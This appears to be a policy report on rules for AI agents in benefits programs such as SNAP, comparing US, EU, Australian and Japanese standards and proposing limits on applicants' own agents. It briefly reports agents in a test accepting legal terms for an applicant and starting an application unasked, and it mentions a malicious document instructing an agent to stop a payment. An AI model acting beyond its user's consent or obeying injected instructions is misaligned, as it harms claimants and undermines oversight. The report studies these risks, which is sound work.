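Many of the extra claims may come from people who should have been getting help all along. Schmitz told TechCrunch that in the vast majority of the cases his team found, people were claiming something they had a right to claim, according to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. But having the right to file an appeal doesn't mean a person is likely to win it, and the researchers found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances of success in the German social courts.

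Daw and colleagues argue that difficult applications often stop eligible people from getting benefits. They are responding to some economists who defend this friction because they expect it to deter people who don't really need the help. The state SNAP records described earlier support Daw and colleagues, since many people with no earnings lost their benefits although they were presumably still eligible. Loosemore argues that the people most in need are the most likely to fail at complicated forms, and that their problems return later at greater public expense. He gives no figures for that expense, but his first claim fits the SNAP evidence better than the idea that paperwork selects the neediest.

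If agents bring eligible people into the program, the extra demand serves SNAP's purpose. But those people benefit only if the office can decide their cases. In the example above, 142 more people apply each week, but the office can decide only 50 more cases. Waits get longer, including for people who applied without an agent. Because SNAP pays from the filing date, an eligible applicant eventually gets the money for the weeks she waited, but she doesn't have it for food during those weeks. If she can't get through to the office for an interview, she may not get benefits at all.

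States could tell which kind of surge they have by counting procedural denials separately from denials based on the facts, such as income above the limit. If applications rise but the share denied on the facts stays level, the new applicants are about as likely to be eligible as earlier ones, and the state needs more capacity. If that share rises, agents may be encouraging ineligible people to apply. Better eligibility checks before filing would then reduce the load without making the process harder for everyone else.

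## Which rules already apply, and what do they leave out?

An agency that uses AI to clear a backlog is already subject to some rules. Several governments have published safeguards, but most are advice, apply only to national agencies or have yet to take effect. Axios reported in June 2026 that advocates saw little evidence of safeguards around states' benefits AI. Nearly all the published safeguards cover agents used by agencies, so very few apply to an applicant's agent that ticks a legal declaration for its user.

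### The 2024 federal frameworks

The most complete US guidance on AI in benefits is a pair of documents that President Biden ordered in autumn 2023 and the departments responsible for SNAP and Medicaid published on April 29, 2024. USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 16 nutrition programs. The document from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) covers the benefits that HHS funds and states run, including Medicaid.

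USDA's recommendations addressed many of the failures in Michigan and the Netherlands. USDA said that AI should not make an adverse decision by itself. A trained caseworker with the power to overrule the software should check every recommended denial, not just confirm that a batch of cases ran. Staff who use AI to calculate benefits should know how to calculate them without it. If staff are accepting the tool's output without scrutiny, the agency should stop using the tool until it has fixed the process and retrained them.

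Claimants should get the main reason for an adverse action, which USDA says includes procedural denials. A person should hear the first appeal, even if the claimant doesn't ask for a human reviewer. Application forms should disclose AI that works behind the scenes. People who don't want to use a public-facing AI tool should have an alternative without a disproportionately long wait. Agencies should be able to switch off an AI function quickly, without developing new software.

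However, USDA left out software that only follows rules written by people, although it encouraged states to apply the same principles to it. The framework would therefore not have covered Robodebt's income averaging or MiDAS's multiple-choice logic.

HHS made similar recommendations in softer language. USDA wrote that agencies "should ensure" staff can overrule the software, while HHS wrote that they "may seek to" do so and that nothing in its plan was mandatory. HHS also listed summarizing case files as unlikely to affect people's rights, though it said this depends on the context. That is too lenient for benefits, because a summary can leave out evidence.

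HHS planned to spend the following year on harder questions, such as when a claimant must be able to reach a human. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than nine months into that year. HHS had also aligned its plan with a White House memo on federal agencies' use of AI, which the White House replaced in April 2025. The revocation didn't change what states had to do, because neither document had bound them. But the departments lost the instruction under which they might have turned their advice into requirements. States can still copy the recommendations into their own rules.

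### What SNAP requires of automated tools

In November 2024 APHSA (2024), the association of state human services agencies, analyzed the two frameworks together with an older SNAP memo. Only the memo is still working federal guidance. The memo, USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2024), dated January 10, 2024, cited Biden's order as one of its reasons. The department reissued it on February 24, 2025, five weeks after the revocation. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) no longer mentions the order and drops equity from the considerations behind the policy, but leaves the states' duties almost unchanged.

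A state must notify USDA when it introduces bots that follow fixed rules. Illinois, for example, has a bot that processes a household's periodic report if nothing has changed, and passes any other report to a caseworker. Kentucky has a virtual agent that does similar work by phone and records the caller's signature.

A state needs approval before it uses AI, or any software that flags case records for review beyond the normal process. That description fits Michigan's MiCARA and the SAS programs in Nevada and West Virginia. The state's request must explain how the tool will affect privacy, access to SNAP and the work of civil servants, and how the state will limit bias. It must also describe how someone could audit an individual action by the software if a claimant appeals, and how the state will monitor the software's accuracy.

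Every page of the 2025 memo carries a notice that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute authorizes it or a contract includes it. The duty to notify comes from a federal regulation, but the legal basis for requiring approval of AI that stays within existing SNAP policy is less clear. A state that used such AI without approval might therefore be able to argue that it had broken no law.

The memo also sorts tools by technique more than by the harm they can do. Texas has a bot that compares its SNAP records with official death records. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it sends a notice of adverse action. USDA requires only notification for this change, although a mistaken death record could end a living person's food benefits. A machine learning tool that identified families about to miss a renewal would need approval, even if it only sent them a reminder.

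In January 2026, USDA proposed collecting more data about automation when states report major changes, and it accepted comments until March 9. The data could show whether access falls after a state introduces a bot. But because the data would come from states, it would include little about the agents applicants use.

### Who may decide a SNAP claim

The strongest US limit on an agency's agent is a staffing rule that predates language models. Federal law requires state civil servants ("merit system personnel") to certify households for SNAP, as Augusta Free Press explains. An agent may therefore prepare a certification decision but not make it. In Georgia, a bot fills in renewal data and flags mismatches, then a civil servant reviews the case and recertifies the household.

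Contractors' employees may do much of the work surrounding the final decision. USDA's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) describes what they can do, including screening applications, helping people apply and obtaining proof. A state could seek approval to use AI for some of these tasks without having it make the final decision.

The rule is now under review. In March 2025 the federal government's personnel office advised that states may choose their own staffing methods unless a statute or regulation requires a particular one. SNAP has such a statute, and USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of May 14, 2026, announced that the department was studying how the two fit together. In the meantime it invited states to propose demonstration projects in which people outside the civil service certify households. (The branch of USDA that runs SNAP changed its name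 on June 1 from the Food and Nutrition Service to the Food and Nutrition Administration.)

The May memo concerns people and doesn't authorize software to certify anyone. But a contractor paid to decide claims would have good reason to automate as much of the work as possible. If the rule is removed, nothing else in SNAP law so plainly requires a public official to make the decision. Even now the rule is an incomplete protection, because it determines who decides but not how carefully. A caseworker could still comply while approving each of an agent's recommendations after a few seconds.

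### White House and state rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget has stricter rules for what it calls "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, presumes that AI used to decide eligibility for federal benefits is high-impact. An agency must test the system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who run it, and offer the people it affects human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

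These rules are in force, but they bind only federal agencies. The Social Security Administration has to follow them when it uses AI on a disability claim, but Michigan doesn't have to when it uses AI on a SNAP claim, even though the federal government pays for the benefits.

The White House framework of March 2026 contains only recommendations to Congress, so it creates no duties yet. Under its proposal, Congress would override state AI laws that burden developers but leave states free to regulate their own use of AI. If that became law, a state could probably still set conditions for an agent used by its own benefits agency. The state's power to regulate a consumer agent such as Muse would be less certain, and current rules cover consumer agents least.

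State laws cover only parts of the problem. Michigan bans fraud findings made solely by computer, but only for unemployment benefits. Since January 2025, California state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about benefits have had to disclose it and explain how to reach a human employee. But counties run SNAP in California, so the law may not apply to the office an applicant deals with. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Disclosure helps people decide whether to trust a chatbot, but it doesn't correct wrong answers.

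### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding and explicitly mentions benefits. Point 5(a) of its Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to assess eligibility for essential public assistance or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. That would cover an agent that recommends ending a benefit. Software that does only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting documents by type, can be exempt unless it profiles individuals. A model that scores claimants for fraud would therefore normally count as high-risk.

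Developers must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. A benefits agency that uses the system must assess its effects on fundamental rights, assign trained staff to oversee it, and tell claimants that it helps make decisions about them. A claimant who is significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the part AI played.

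The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, claimants depend mostly on older law, above all the EU's data protection regulation. That regulation restricts decisions made *solely* by automated means, so people can dispute whether it covers cases where an official briefly looks at the software's recommendation.

The Act's rule on keeping logs is also weak, particularly for benefits. Agencies must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. Robodebt reached back five years, and the courts took even longer to deal with it. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the Act and still be unable to identify the people its agent had harmed.

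Consumer agents fall outside point 5(a) because they aren't used by or for a public authority. The same language model could be part of a high-risk system when an agency uses it to assess a claim, and part of an ordinary consumer product when the claimant uses it to fill in the form.

### Australia's standard for agents

Australia has gone furthest in writing requirements specifically for agents. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced them on June 4, 2026. Its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* adds 25 criteria to the government's general AI standard and extends an existing one. The table lists all 26.

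| Criterion | Force | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AGT.1.1 | Must | Define each agent's responsibilities and name a human accountable for its decisions |
| AGT.1.2 | Must | Keep people overseeing the agents and able to intervene |
| AGT.1.3 | Must | Explain how the system reaches decisions |
| AGT.1.4 | Should | Set up a layer of software that assigns and coordinates tasks |
| AGT.2.1 | Should | Control what agents remember and keep the required records |
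| AGT.3.1 | Must | Define goals and give each agent a narrow role |
| AGT.3.2 | Must | Set the order of tasks |
| AGT.3.3 | Must | Give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs |
| AGT.3.4 | Must | Build in self-correction, fail-safes and kill switches |
| AGT.3.5 | Should | List and limit each agent's tools |
| AGT.3.6 | Should | Map decision points so that agents can't bypass approvals |
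| AGT.3.7 | Should | Plan for growth and for links to outside systems |
| AGT.4.1 | Must | Secure the data that agents exchange |
| AGT.4.2 | Should | Route tasks to suitable agents |
| AGT.5.1 | Must | Choose technology that suits the task |
| AGT.5.2 | Should | Weigh models' ability, cost, speed and privacy |
| AGT.5.3 | Should | Choose suitable prompting techniques |
| AGT.6.1 | Must | Test agents on unexpected inputs |
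| AGT.6.2 | Must | Test how agents use their tools |
| AGT.6.3 | Must | Test how agents interact with surrounding systems |
| AGT.6.4 | Must | Test how agents store and retrieve information |
| AGT.7.1 | Should | Select tools with clear permissions and log their use |
| AGT.7.2 | Should | List the protocols agents use to communicate |
| AGT.8.1 | Must | Monitor agents continuously |
| AGT.8.2 | Should | Set up central oversight of all agents |
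| 147 | Must | Securely shut down agents that are no longer in use |

The word "must" is less binding here than it sounds. Since December 15, 2025, DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) has imposed mandatory requirements on most federal departments and agencies. But the policy only "strongly recommends" the technical standard, according to ACS (2025), the professional association for Australia's technology sector. DTA explains that an agency that adopts the standard becomes accountable for meeting its required criteria. The addendum is best practice guidance that agencies using AI agents are "expected to apply."

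Several criteria would suit a benefits office well. DTA wants each agent to have separate credentials and no power to give itself more access (AGT.3.3). An agent that reads pay stubs would then be unable to stop a payment, whatever instructions a malicious document contained. DTA also suggests logging, approving and versioning prompts as an agency would other controlled records (AGT.5.3). If someone changed an agent's instructions in March and denials jumped in April, the agency could find the cause and restore the old version.

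Other rules need tightening before they could protect claimants. AGT.1.2 accepts a "human-on-the-loop," who watches an agent work and intervenes when necessary. This is reasonable for appointment reminders, but an agent issuing debt notices could send thousands of letters before the official noticed a mistake.

Good records are also partly optional. In AGT.2.1, its clearest statement on the subject, DTA says that every prompt, input and output "should" be captured. It also uses "should" for the tool logs described under AGT.7.1. DTA's criterion 147 has an agency remove or repurpose an agent's logs when it retires the agent. Public records laws may require the agency to keep those logs, but a benefits standard should settle whether agencies must keep them, because they are especially likely to retire agents that have made serious mistakes.

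The testing criteria describe what to measure but set no pass marks. DTA recommends comparing an agent's results with known correct answers, but an agency could comply even if its agent got 10% of them wrong. For monitoring, DTA asks agencies to watch for "goal drift," in which an agent stops pursuing the objective it was given. But an agent told to reduce payment errors could keep pursuing that objective and still drive away eligible families by demanding more documents.

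DTA calls for authentication, encryption and audit logs for data that agents exchange. These would help establish which of an agency's agents changed a record, but not whether a claimant had authorized her own agent to request the change.

In its overview, DTA matches the 26 criteria to risks such as data leaks, cascading errors and unclear accountability. None of the criteria requires an agency to tell claimants that an AI agent handled their case or to offer them an appeal. The general standard also excludes "automated decision-making", although it covers AI used for administrative decisions. An agency could read this as exempting a formula with no AI in it, so Australia's most detailed rules for automated systems might not have applied to Robodebt.

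### Japan's rules for officials

Japan's rules apply to the officials who use agents as well as those who build and manage them. On October 20, 2026, the country's Digital Agency began adding agents to Gennai, an AI service available to about 180,000 government staff, and published a standard for using it. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) describes separate duties for users, managers in each ministry and Gennai's developers.

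Officials must check, correct or stop the agent at suitable points in their work. They must confirm important facts in laws or other primary sources, and redo calculations by another method. They must not copy unchecked AI output into official documents, or run an agent if they don't understand what it is about to do. If something goes wrong, they must stop the agent immediately and tell a manager. Developers must keep audit records that nobody can alter.

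Access depends on how much the agent can do. Officials must accept a warning before using the simpler tool, a chat agent that searches the web and works with files. The more powerful tool can chain hundreds of steps, so officials must first pass a literacy check and get a manager's confirmation. The agency aims to introduce it by about the end of December 2026.

Under one rule, officials may use AI to look up a person only when their duties require it, and may not use it to infer undeclared beliefs or predict the person's behavior. Taken literally, this would stop an official from asking Gennai which claimants are likely to commit fraud. Some US states have bought software for a similar purpose.

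The standard covers central government staff using one system. Local authorities, which handle public assistance claims in Japan, can treat it as a model but don't have to follow it. As 春夏冬 notes, the Digital Agency plans to release the software for free around February 2027, so local authorities may get the agents before they have comparable rules.

### Where the rules run out

The table compares these instruments with seven needs that arise in a claim. "Consent" means the applicant's permission for what an agent does in her name, and "notice" means telling her that AI is involved. "Partly" means an instrument covers the subject but does not fully meet the need.

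| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Applicant's agents | Consent | Signing | Notice | Appeal | Logging | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP application and hearing rules | Binding on states | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| SNAP automation memo | Current guidance | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Merit-staff rule | Binding on states, under review | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
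| USDA framework | Advice, underlying order revoked | No | Opt-out only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| HHS plan | Advice, underlying order revoked | No | Opt-out only | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| White House high-impact rules | Binding on federal agencies | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| California and Texas disclosure laws | Binding on state agencies | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
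| EU AI Act, point 5(a) | Applies from December 2027 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Australian addendum | Recommended to federal agencies | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Japan's Gennai standard | In force for officials using Gennai | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The "no" entries under notice and appeal are less serious than they look, because other laws often provide those protections. For example, a SNAP claimant can ask for a hearing whether or not AI helped deny her claim. The seven columns also leave out an important effect of the merit-staff rule.

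There is no such backup for applicants' agents. SNAP's signature rules are written for a human signer and don't settle what happens when an agent clicks "Submit" after its user has typed "apply for food stamps for me." If the agent invented an answer on the form, the rules treat it as the applicant's statement. General consumer law may help the applicant if the company misled her about the product, but it doesn't require an agent to show her each answer before filing.

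Incident reporting requirements are also weak in the United States. If a consumer agent misread the same question on 5,000 SNAP forms, no rule in the table would require its developer to tell the states, and each caseworker would see only what looked like one applicant's odd mistake.

### Is a separate benefits standard worth having?

One argument for a separate standard is that general rules leave out details that benefits depend on. A general rule can require an agent to be accurate, but it won't specify that the agent must distinguish refusing to cooperate from failing to cooperate, or that it should file early. If no standard covers these points, each developer will decide them in its own way, usually without telling applicants.

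Loosemore argues that norms for public services should not simply follow those of online commerce. This seems right for benefits. A shopper whose agent orders the wrong shoes can return them or use another store, but an applicant has only one state agency to apply to and may have to repay months of benefits if her agent reports the wrong income. A shopping agent can reasonably guess which delivery window its user would prefer, but guessing is dangerous on a form that asks who lives in the household.

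Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America, warns that added process can protect a poor status quo. Benefits staff already make many wrong decisions without AI, and those errors continue while a tool that could reduce them is under review. Large contractors can also handle paperwork that a small nonprofit can't, so a demanding standard could leave states with fewer and worse products.

The disagreement depends largely on what share of tools are harmful and how long a harmful one would run unnoticed. Suppose a review takes six months. If a good tool would save 500 households a month from wrongly losing benefits, the delay means 3,000 households lose them. If a bad tool would wrongly cut off 500 households a month and ran for 22 months before anyone stopped it, as happened with MiDAS, it would harm 11,000. A review that catches every bad tool would therefore prevent more harm than it causes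 if more than about 21% of tools are bad.

That threshold changes with what the tool does. A long review is hard to justify for a tool that can do no worse than send useless reminders, because a bad one harms almost nobody. If a tool can end benefits or generate fraud accusations, review is worthwhile even when few such tools are bad. Pahlka's warning is therefore a good argument against imposing the same process on every tool, as the SNAP memo nearly does for AI, but a weaker one against strict rules for adverse actions.

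A shared standard could also reduce administrative work. Each state now has to work out for itself what to ask a supplier and how to test the supplier's claims. If states accepted the results of one published test, a supplier could take it once instead of answering 50 different questionnaires. This would work only if states gave up some of their own requirements, which they may not want to do.

Another objection is that a benefits standard would duplicate general work on agents. NIST, the US standards agency, already has an initiative on agents that covers how to identify them, and benefits agencies have no reason to invent their own encryption or login methods. Adding specific criteria to a general standard, as Australia does, avoids most of this duplication. A benefits addendum could be short if it dealt only with what general standards omit, such as statements made in an applicant's name,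 signatures, adverse actions and the records needed to reverse them. When agencies use software to do these things, the addendum should apply even if the software is only a simple formula, because Robodebt wrongly estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26.

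## What should an applicant's own agent be allowed to do?

The lack of rules for applicants' software caused trouble long before AI agents existed. In early 2015 Intuit, the maker of the tax program TurboTax, launched Benefit Assist, a feature that checked whether people doing their taxes might qualify for SNAP and let them apply. It filled in the state's paper form and faxed it. According to Propel, Intuit had not coordinated this with the states. Like today's consumer agents, Benefit Assist was a private product that dealt with agencies that had never approved it, though it did not use a language model.

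### What happened with Benefit Assist

Some of the SNAP applications that Intuit faxed to states contained only special characters and symbols, and others lacked the instructions page or the voter registration form. In its *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015), the USDA Food and Nutrition Service told states to process any application that had a name, an address and a signature, and to accept signatures drawn with a mouse or finger. This low bar protects applicants by securing their filing date, but it also requires offices to work on poor applications. The agency encouraged states to contact people whose forms lacked one of the three items, but caseworkers can't do that when a fax contains only symbols.

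USDA learned of Benefit Assist only when states began asking about it, and it had no legal power to make Intuit change or stop it. After states raised concerns, Intuit stopped sending applications on January 30, giving maintenance and refinement as the official reason. According to *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), a letter from North Carolina's Department of Health and Human Services to its counties, Intuit promised on February 2 to let the state review a new version before it went live, but by February 6 the system was running again without the state's knowledge, this time sending users to the state's own website.

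North Carolina officials also thought Benefit Assist was giving people the wrong benefit amounts. Some households already on SNAP believed its figure over their caseworker's and reapplied to get it. A tax return covers last year's income, while SNAP benefits depend on what a household earns now, which may explain the errors. A week later, North Carolina DHHS (2015) told counties that it was collecting figures on what the faxes had cost them.

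Benefit Assist continued after the faxes stopped. Intuit announced in October 2016 that it had added a phone discount program to the product that year and was releasing the code for anyone to use. Propel, however, describes the episode as a shutdown that left countless families in the dark.

Propel also says Intuit listed itself on the applications as the "authorized representative," a formal role in SNAP. The federal guidance doesn't mention this and treats the applicants as having signed for themselves. If they did sign, requiring a human signature wasn't enough to prevent unreadable forms or misleading estimates.

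### Assisters, preparers and representatives

People have long helped one another with government paperwork, and Propel sorts these helpers into three legal roles. The table gives a US example of each.

| Role | Example | What the helper does | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assister | SNAP outreach worker | Explains the program, gathers documents, prepares the form | The applicant |
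| Preparer | Paid tax preparer | Prepares a return and takes responsibility for the work | The client owes the tax, but the preparer can face penalties |
| Representative | SNAP authorized representative | Signs, attends the interview, reports changes | Usually the household, though the state can bar the representative |

In SNAP, representatives mostly don't absorb the legal risk of acting for someone, although Propel says they do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a state must warn a household that it will have to repay any excess benefits that result from its representative's mistakes, with an exception for treatment centers and group homes. Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *Authorized Representative* (2024) and CalFresh Guide's *Authorized representatives* give the same rule for Georgia and California. Georgia can bar a representative who knowingly gave false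 information, but only for a year. The Missouri Department of Social Services (2022), by contrast, warns representatives that they may be liable for overpayments they cause.

Unlike other helpers, representatives can speak for the household. North Carolina DHHS's *Authorized Representative* (2021) requires them to certify that the information they give is true and complete. For that reason, federal rules require a representative to be an adult who knows enough about the household's circumstances and has been named in writing by a responsible household member.

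Massachusetts has a useful role for helpers with less authority than a representative. Massachusetts Law Reform Institute's *Assisting SNAP Households* (2018) explains that a friend or food pantry can get information from the agency and help fix a case if the client has signed and dated a note, even a handwritten one. The permission lasts a year. Only a representative can sign an application or report a change for the client.

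### Is an agent an assister?

Propel argues that AI agents should start as assisters because the other two roles require someone who can bear legal liability, which agents can't do under current US law. The assister role also has decades of established practice. It would let agents do most of the tedious work while applicants remained responsible for what they submit.

The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the argument about liability. TurboTax couldn't bear liability either, but its developer, Intuit, could. A law or contract could likewise make an agent's developer pay for the agent's mistakes. A SNAP household also usually has to repay an overpayment whether it had an assister or a representative, so liability can't be the main difference between those roles.

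A better argument is that a signature is meant to have someone who knows the facts vouch for them. An agent has only the information its user has given it and what it can find in documents. It may have no record that the user's brother moved in last week, so it can't sensibly swear that nobody has joined the household.

Treating agents as assisters doesn't settle who pays for their mistakes. Suppose an agent's mistakes cause overpayments averaging $600 in one of every 100 applications. The developer could reimburse all those households for $6 per application, and would then have a reason to fix the mistakes. Without reimbursement, each household would have to repay about $600 itself, which could be several months of food money.

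A guarantee that covered only overpayments would give the developer a financial reason to have the agent overstate people's income, so the guarantee would also have to cover benefits lost through the agent's errors. Even then, a developer might turn away people with complicated cases, who need the help most, and a small nonprofit might be unable to afford the guarantee.

The assister role may also be too narrow for people who can't manage their own case, for example because of dementia or a long hospital stay. A daughter who can help such a person could become the representative and use an agent as her assister. She would check and sign the form, so the agent would need no new legal powers.

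An organization could represent an applicant who has no relative or friend to do it. Texas HHSC (2021), the state's health and human services commission, lets people on Medicaid name an organization as their representative, which can then sign applications, complete renewals and receive notices. An accountable nonprofit could use an agent for that work, with a named employee making the decisions. Under Georgia's SNAP rules, if an employer represents five or more households, the state may check that each household freely asked for help and that the employer has described the household's circumstances correctly. A company whose agent represented thousands of households would deserve at least as much scrutiny.

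States would struggle to justify banning agents altogether when they allow a neighbor to fill in the same form. The White House's March 2026 framework opposes undue burdens on using AI for anything that would be lawful without it. That position supports letting agents prepare applications, but it doesn't give them a right to do anything an unauthorized human helper isn't allowed to do.

### The Benefits Navigation Agent Standard

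In July 2026 Propel announced that it had started work on a public "Benefits Navigation Agent Standard." The standard is meant to cover consent, safe connections to states' eligibility systems, and auditable records. Propel is modeling it on two voluntary standards: the General Transit Feed Specification, a shared format for bus and train timetables, and Financial Data Exchange's standard for sharing bank data.

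The proposal is at an early stage. It consists of four design principles and an invitation to states, technologists and benefits-assistance organizations to develop the principles together. Propel had posted no follow-up by late September.

Propel has a stake in the rules. It serves more than 5 million SNAP recipients a month and sells services to states. In *Helping states solve their biggest SNAP & Medicaid challenges*, it offers to reduce states' payment error rates and calls to their phone lines. It is also testing its own agent. Propel's experience makes it well placed to write practical rules, but it could favor ones that its own product already meets.

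**Identifying and tracking AI-assisted cases.** Propel wants agents to be open about their role instead of impersonating their users. BenefitsCal, California's application website, already lets a helper mark a case as AI-assisted, and elsewhere an agent could upload a cover page saying so. Agencies would then monitor whether these cases had unusual problems, such as more procedural denials. The label should include the product and version, because a state that saw the same mistake on 5,000 forms would need to know which developer to contact. But a caseworker who sees "AI" on a form may suspect fraud and ask for more proof, which would give applicants a reason to hide the help. A state could avoid this by showing the label to the staff who monitor errors but not to caseworkers.

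Despite its name, Propel's "Assist, don't sign" principle would allow an agent to sign or tick a legal acknowledgment if the user also sees the complete text. But displaying the terms doesn't show that the user agreed to them, and in Propel's test both agents accepted such terms for the applicant. A clearer rule would have the agent stop and explain the terms, then leave the final click to the user or an authorized representative. People who can't use a mouse or read the screen need another way to agree, such as a signature by phone, which some states already accept.

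**Users should keep control of their accounts.** They should always be able to get into their benefits account directly and withdraw the agent's access without harming their case. An agent that opened an account with its own email address would break this rule, because the user might never see an interview notice. A similar problem can arise with human representatives under Texas's Medicaid policy. If a recipient and a representative have the same mailing address, the state sends letters only to the representative. A user who cancels an agent subscription should keep the password, the documents and a list of upcoming deadlines.

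**Users should review whatever affects eligibility.** Propel wants agents to produce careful pre-filled forms for people to check. On a long form, users could reasonably skip questions that don't affect the result, but someone has to work out which those are. For example, savings can decide a case in Texas but usually make no difference in California. Reviewing the answers also won't reveal a question the agent never asked, such as whether an older applicant has medical bills that could raise her benefit.

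A review also achieves little if people approve everything, as half the participants did with the SNAP chatbot described earlier. The agent could make errors easier to notice by showing where each answer came from. For example, it could write "Income: $980, from four pay stubs" instead of just "Income: $980", which doesn't show whether the agent read the number or guessed it. The user could then check the number against the pay stubs.

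Propel leaves open how systems should manage access and consent, and whether agencies should treat AI-assisted cases the same as human-assisted ones. Agencies should decide both kinds of case the same way, because an applicant's income is the same no matter who enters it. But they should monitor AI-assisted cases differently, because a faulty agent could affect thousands of cases, compared with dozens for a careless outreach worker.

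None of the four principles specifies whose interests the agent must serve. Suppose a state pays a company to lower its payment error rate, and the company's agent also tells applicants what to report. Advice that reduces errors often helps both the state and the applicant, but an agent could also reduce errors by discouraging people with complicated cases from applying. The standard should require the agent to act for the applicant and tell her who pays for it. It should also limit what the company can do with her data. Propel's app already shows an offer for discounted home internet below the user's SNAP balance. That offer may save someone money, but an agent that sees a person's rent, wages and debts could show her far more intrusive advertising.

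### An application with irregular pay

A hypothetical applicant, Maria Cole, illustrates how the principles would work. She lives alone and waits tables. Over the past four weeks she earned $310, $0, $180 and $420, and she has lost the pay stub for the $180. She has $60 in the bank, and her rent and utilities come to $1,400 a month.

Her agent should first help her file the minimum application. She reads the terms and signs that day, before she has found the missing stub. The application carries a label saying that an agent helped.

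Income is the riskiest part of the form. If the agent treated her latest pay stub as typical and multiplied it by 4.3, the usual number of weeks in a month for SNAP, it would enter $1,806. She would then look ineligible in a state that applies the federal limit of roughly $1,700 a month for one person. Averaging all four weeks gives $978. But suppose the agent shows her this figure and she explains that she earned nothing in the second week because the restaurant had closed for repairs. Leaving that week out gives $1,304.

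The agent should record all four weeks and her explanation, and let the caseworker decide which weeks best predict her income, rather than choose between the last two figures itself. Under either figure, her income and savings together are less than her rent and utilities, so she qualifies for expedited service and should get benefits within seven days. With the $1,806 guess, she would not have appeared to qualify. A good assister would tell her about expedited service, but none of the four principles requires an agent to do so.

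The lost pay stub needn't hold up her food benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the state must verify the applicant's identity in expedited cases, but it can't miss the seven-day deadline solely because it hasn't verified her income. The state must also help her get proof promptly, and it can use a "collateral contact," someone, such as her manager, who can confirm her earnings. The agent should say on the form that the stub is missing and offer to ask the restaurant for a copy. It should ask Cole before contacting anyone, because she may not want her manager to know she is applying for food assistance.

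She still has to provide the proof later. If she applied by the 15th of the month, the state can approve one month of benefits and require the missing proof before it pays for more. The agent should put the deadline for the proof in her calendar and keep reminding her, since a household that got help in a week can still lose it a month later if it hasn't sent the pay stub.

Cole's hours will keep changing once she is on SNAP. Many households need to report only certain changes between renewals, such as income rising above a set limit. Propel's *Using AI tools to help SNAP recipients navigate simplified reporting* points out that unnecessary reports create work for the state, while missed reports can lead to payment errors and repayments. An agent connected to Cole's payroll could tell her when she is close to the limit and draft a report if she crosses it. If it automatically reported every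 week she earned more, it could cause repeated reviews of her case and send the state a wrong payroll record before she had seen it.

Different actions in her case therefore need different kinds of permission:

| Action | Permission the agent should need |
|---|---|
| Explain rules, check the case's status, track deadlines | General permission, which she can withdraw |
| Enter income or household members | Her answer or a document, then her review before filing |
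| Upload a document or contact her employer | Approval for that document or contact |
| Switch from paper letters to email | Her own choice |
| Report a change | Her review of each report |
| Accept legal terms, sign, or withdraw a claim or appeal | Only she or her representative should do this |

These limits make the agent slower. Cole might have to answer several messages during a shift, and someone in a crisis may stop replying. The agent can interrupt less often by asking its questions together, as long as it doesn't guess the answers while it waits.

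### What human helpers can teach

The UK government's AI Studio has approached the same problem by studying how helpers work instead of their legal roles. Downs reports on interviews with carers, advisers, teachers, birth doulas and charity workers in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*. His team drew six lessons. People should be able to find an agent and recognize it as legitimate. The agent should turn vague wishes into separate tasks, keep planning apart from acting, and help people compare possible futures. It should also work with everyone involved in a case and be clear about privacy and its own limits.

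Separating planning from acting would have helped in Propel's test, where ChatGPT began an application as soon as the user asked for food stamps. *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?* (Downs) uses the example of retirement, where people want to compare dates and pension options before they commit. Cole might want to know how extra shifts would affect her SNAP benefits. An agent should be able to work this out without telling the state that her income is about to rise.

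Propel's principles treat "the user" as one person, so they don't account for the lesson about working with everyone involved. A case may involve an applicant, her daughter and an adviser at a food bank. The daughter might need to see the deadlines but not the bank statements, and the adviser might need to correct the form but not sign it. An agent that gave all three the same access would share more than the applicant intended.

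Downs doesn't give the number of interviews, and his lessons come from people helping people, so they may not fully apply to agents. A carer who has known someone for years can often tell when that person has agreed to something without understanding it, but an agent may miss this. A carer also gets tired and stops to ask what to do next, while an agent can work through the night without asking.

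AI Studio's *How might AI agents make work visible?* addresses this by showing people what an agent proposes to do, what it is doing and what comes next. In its example, someone is moving house and the agent notices that nobody has booked a survey, so the user can book one or ask for a reminder. For Cole, the missing task might be an interview she hasn't scheduled.

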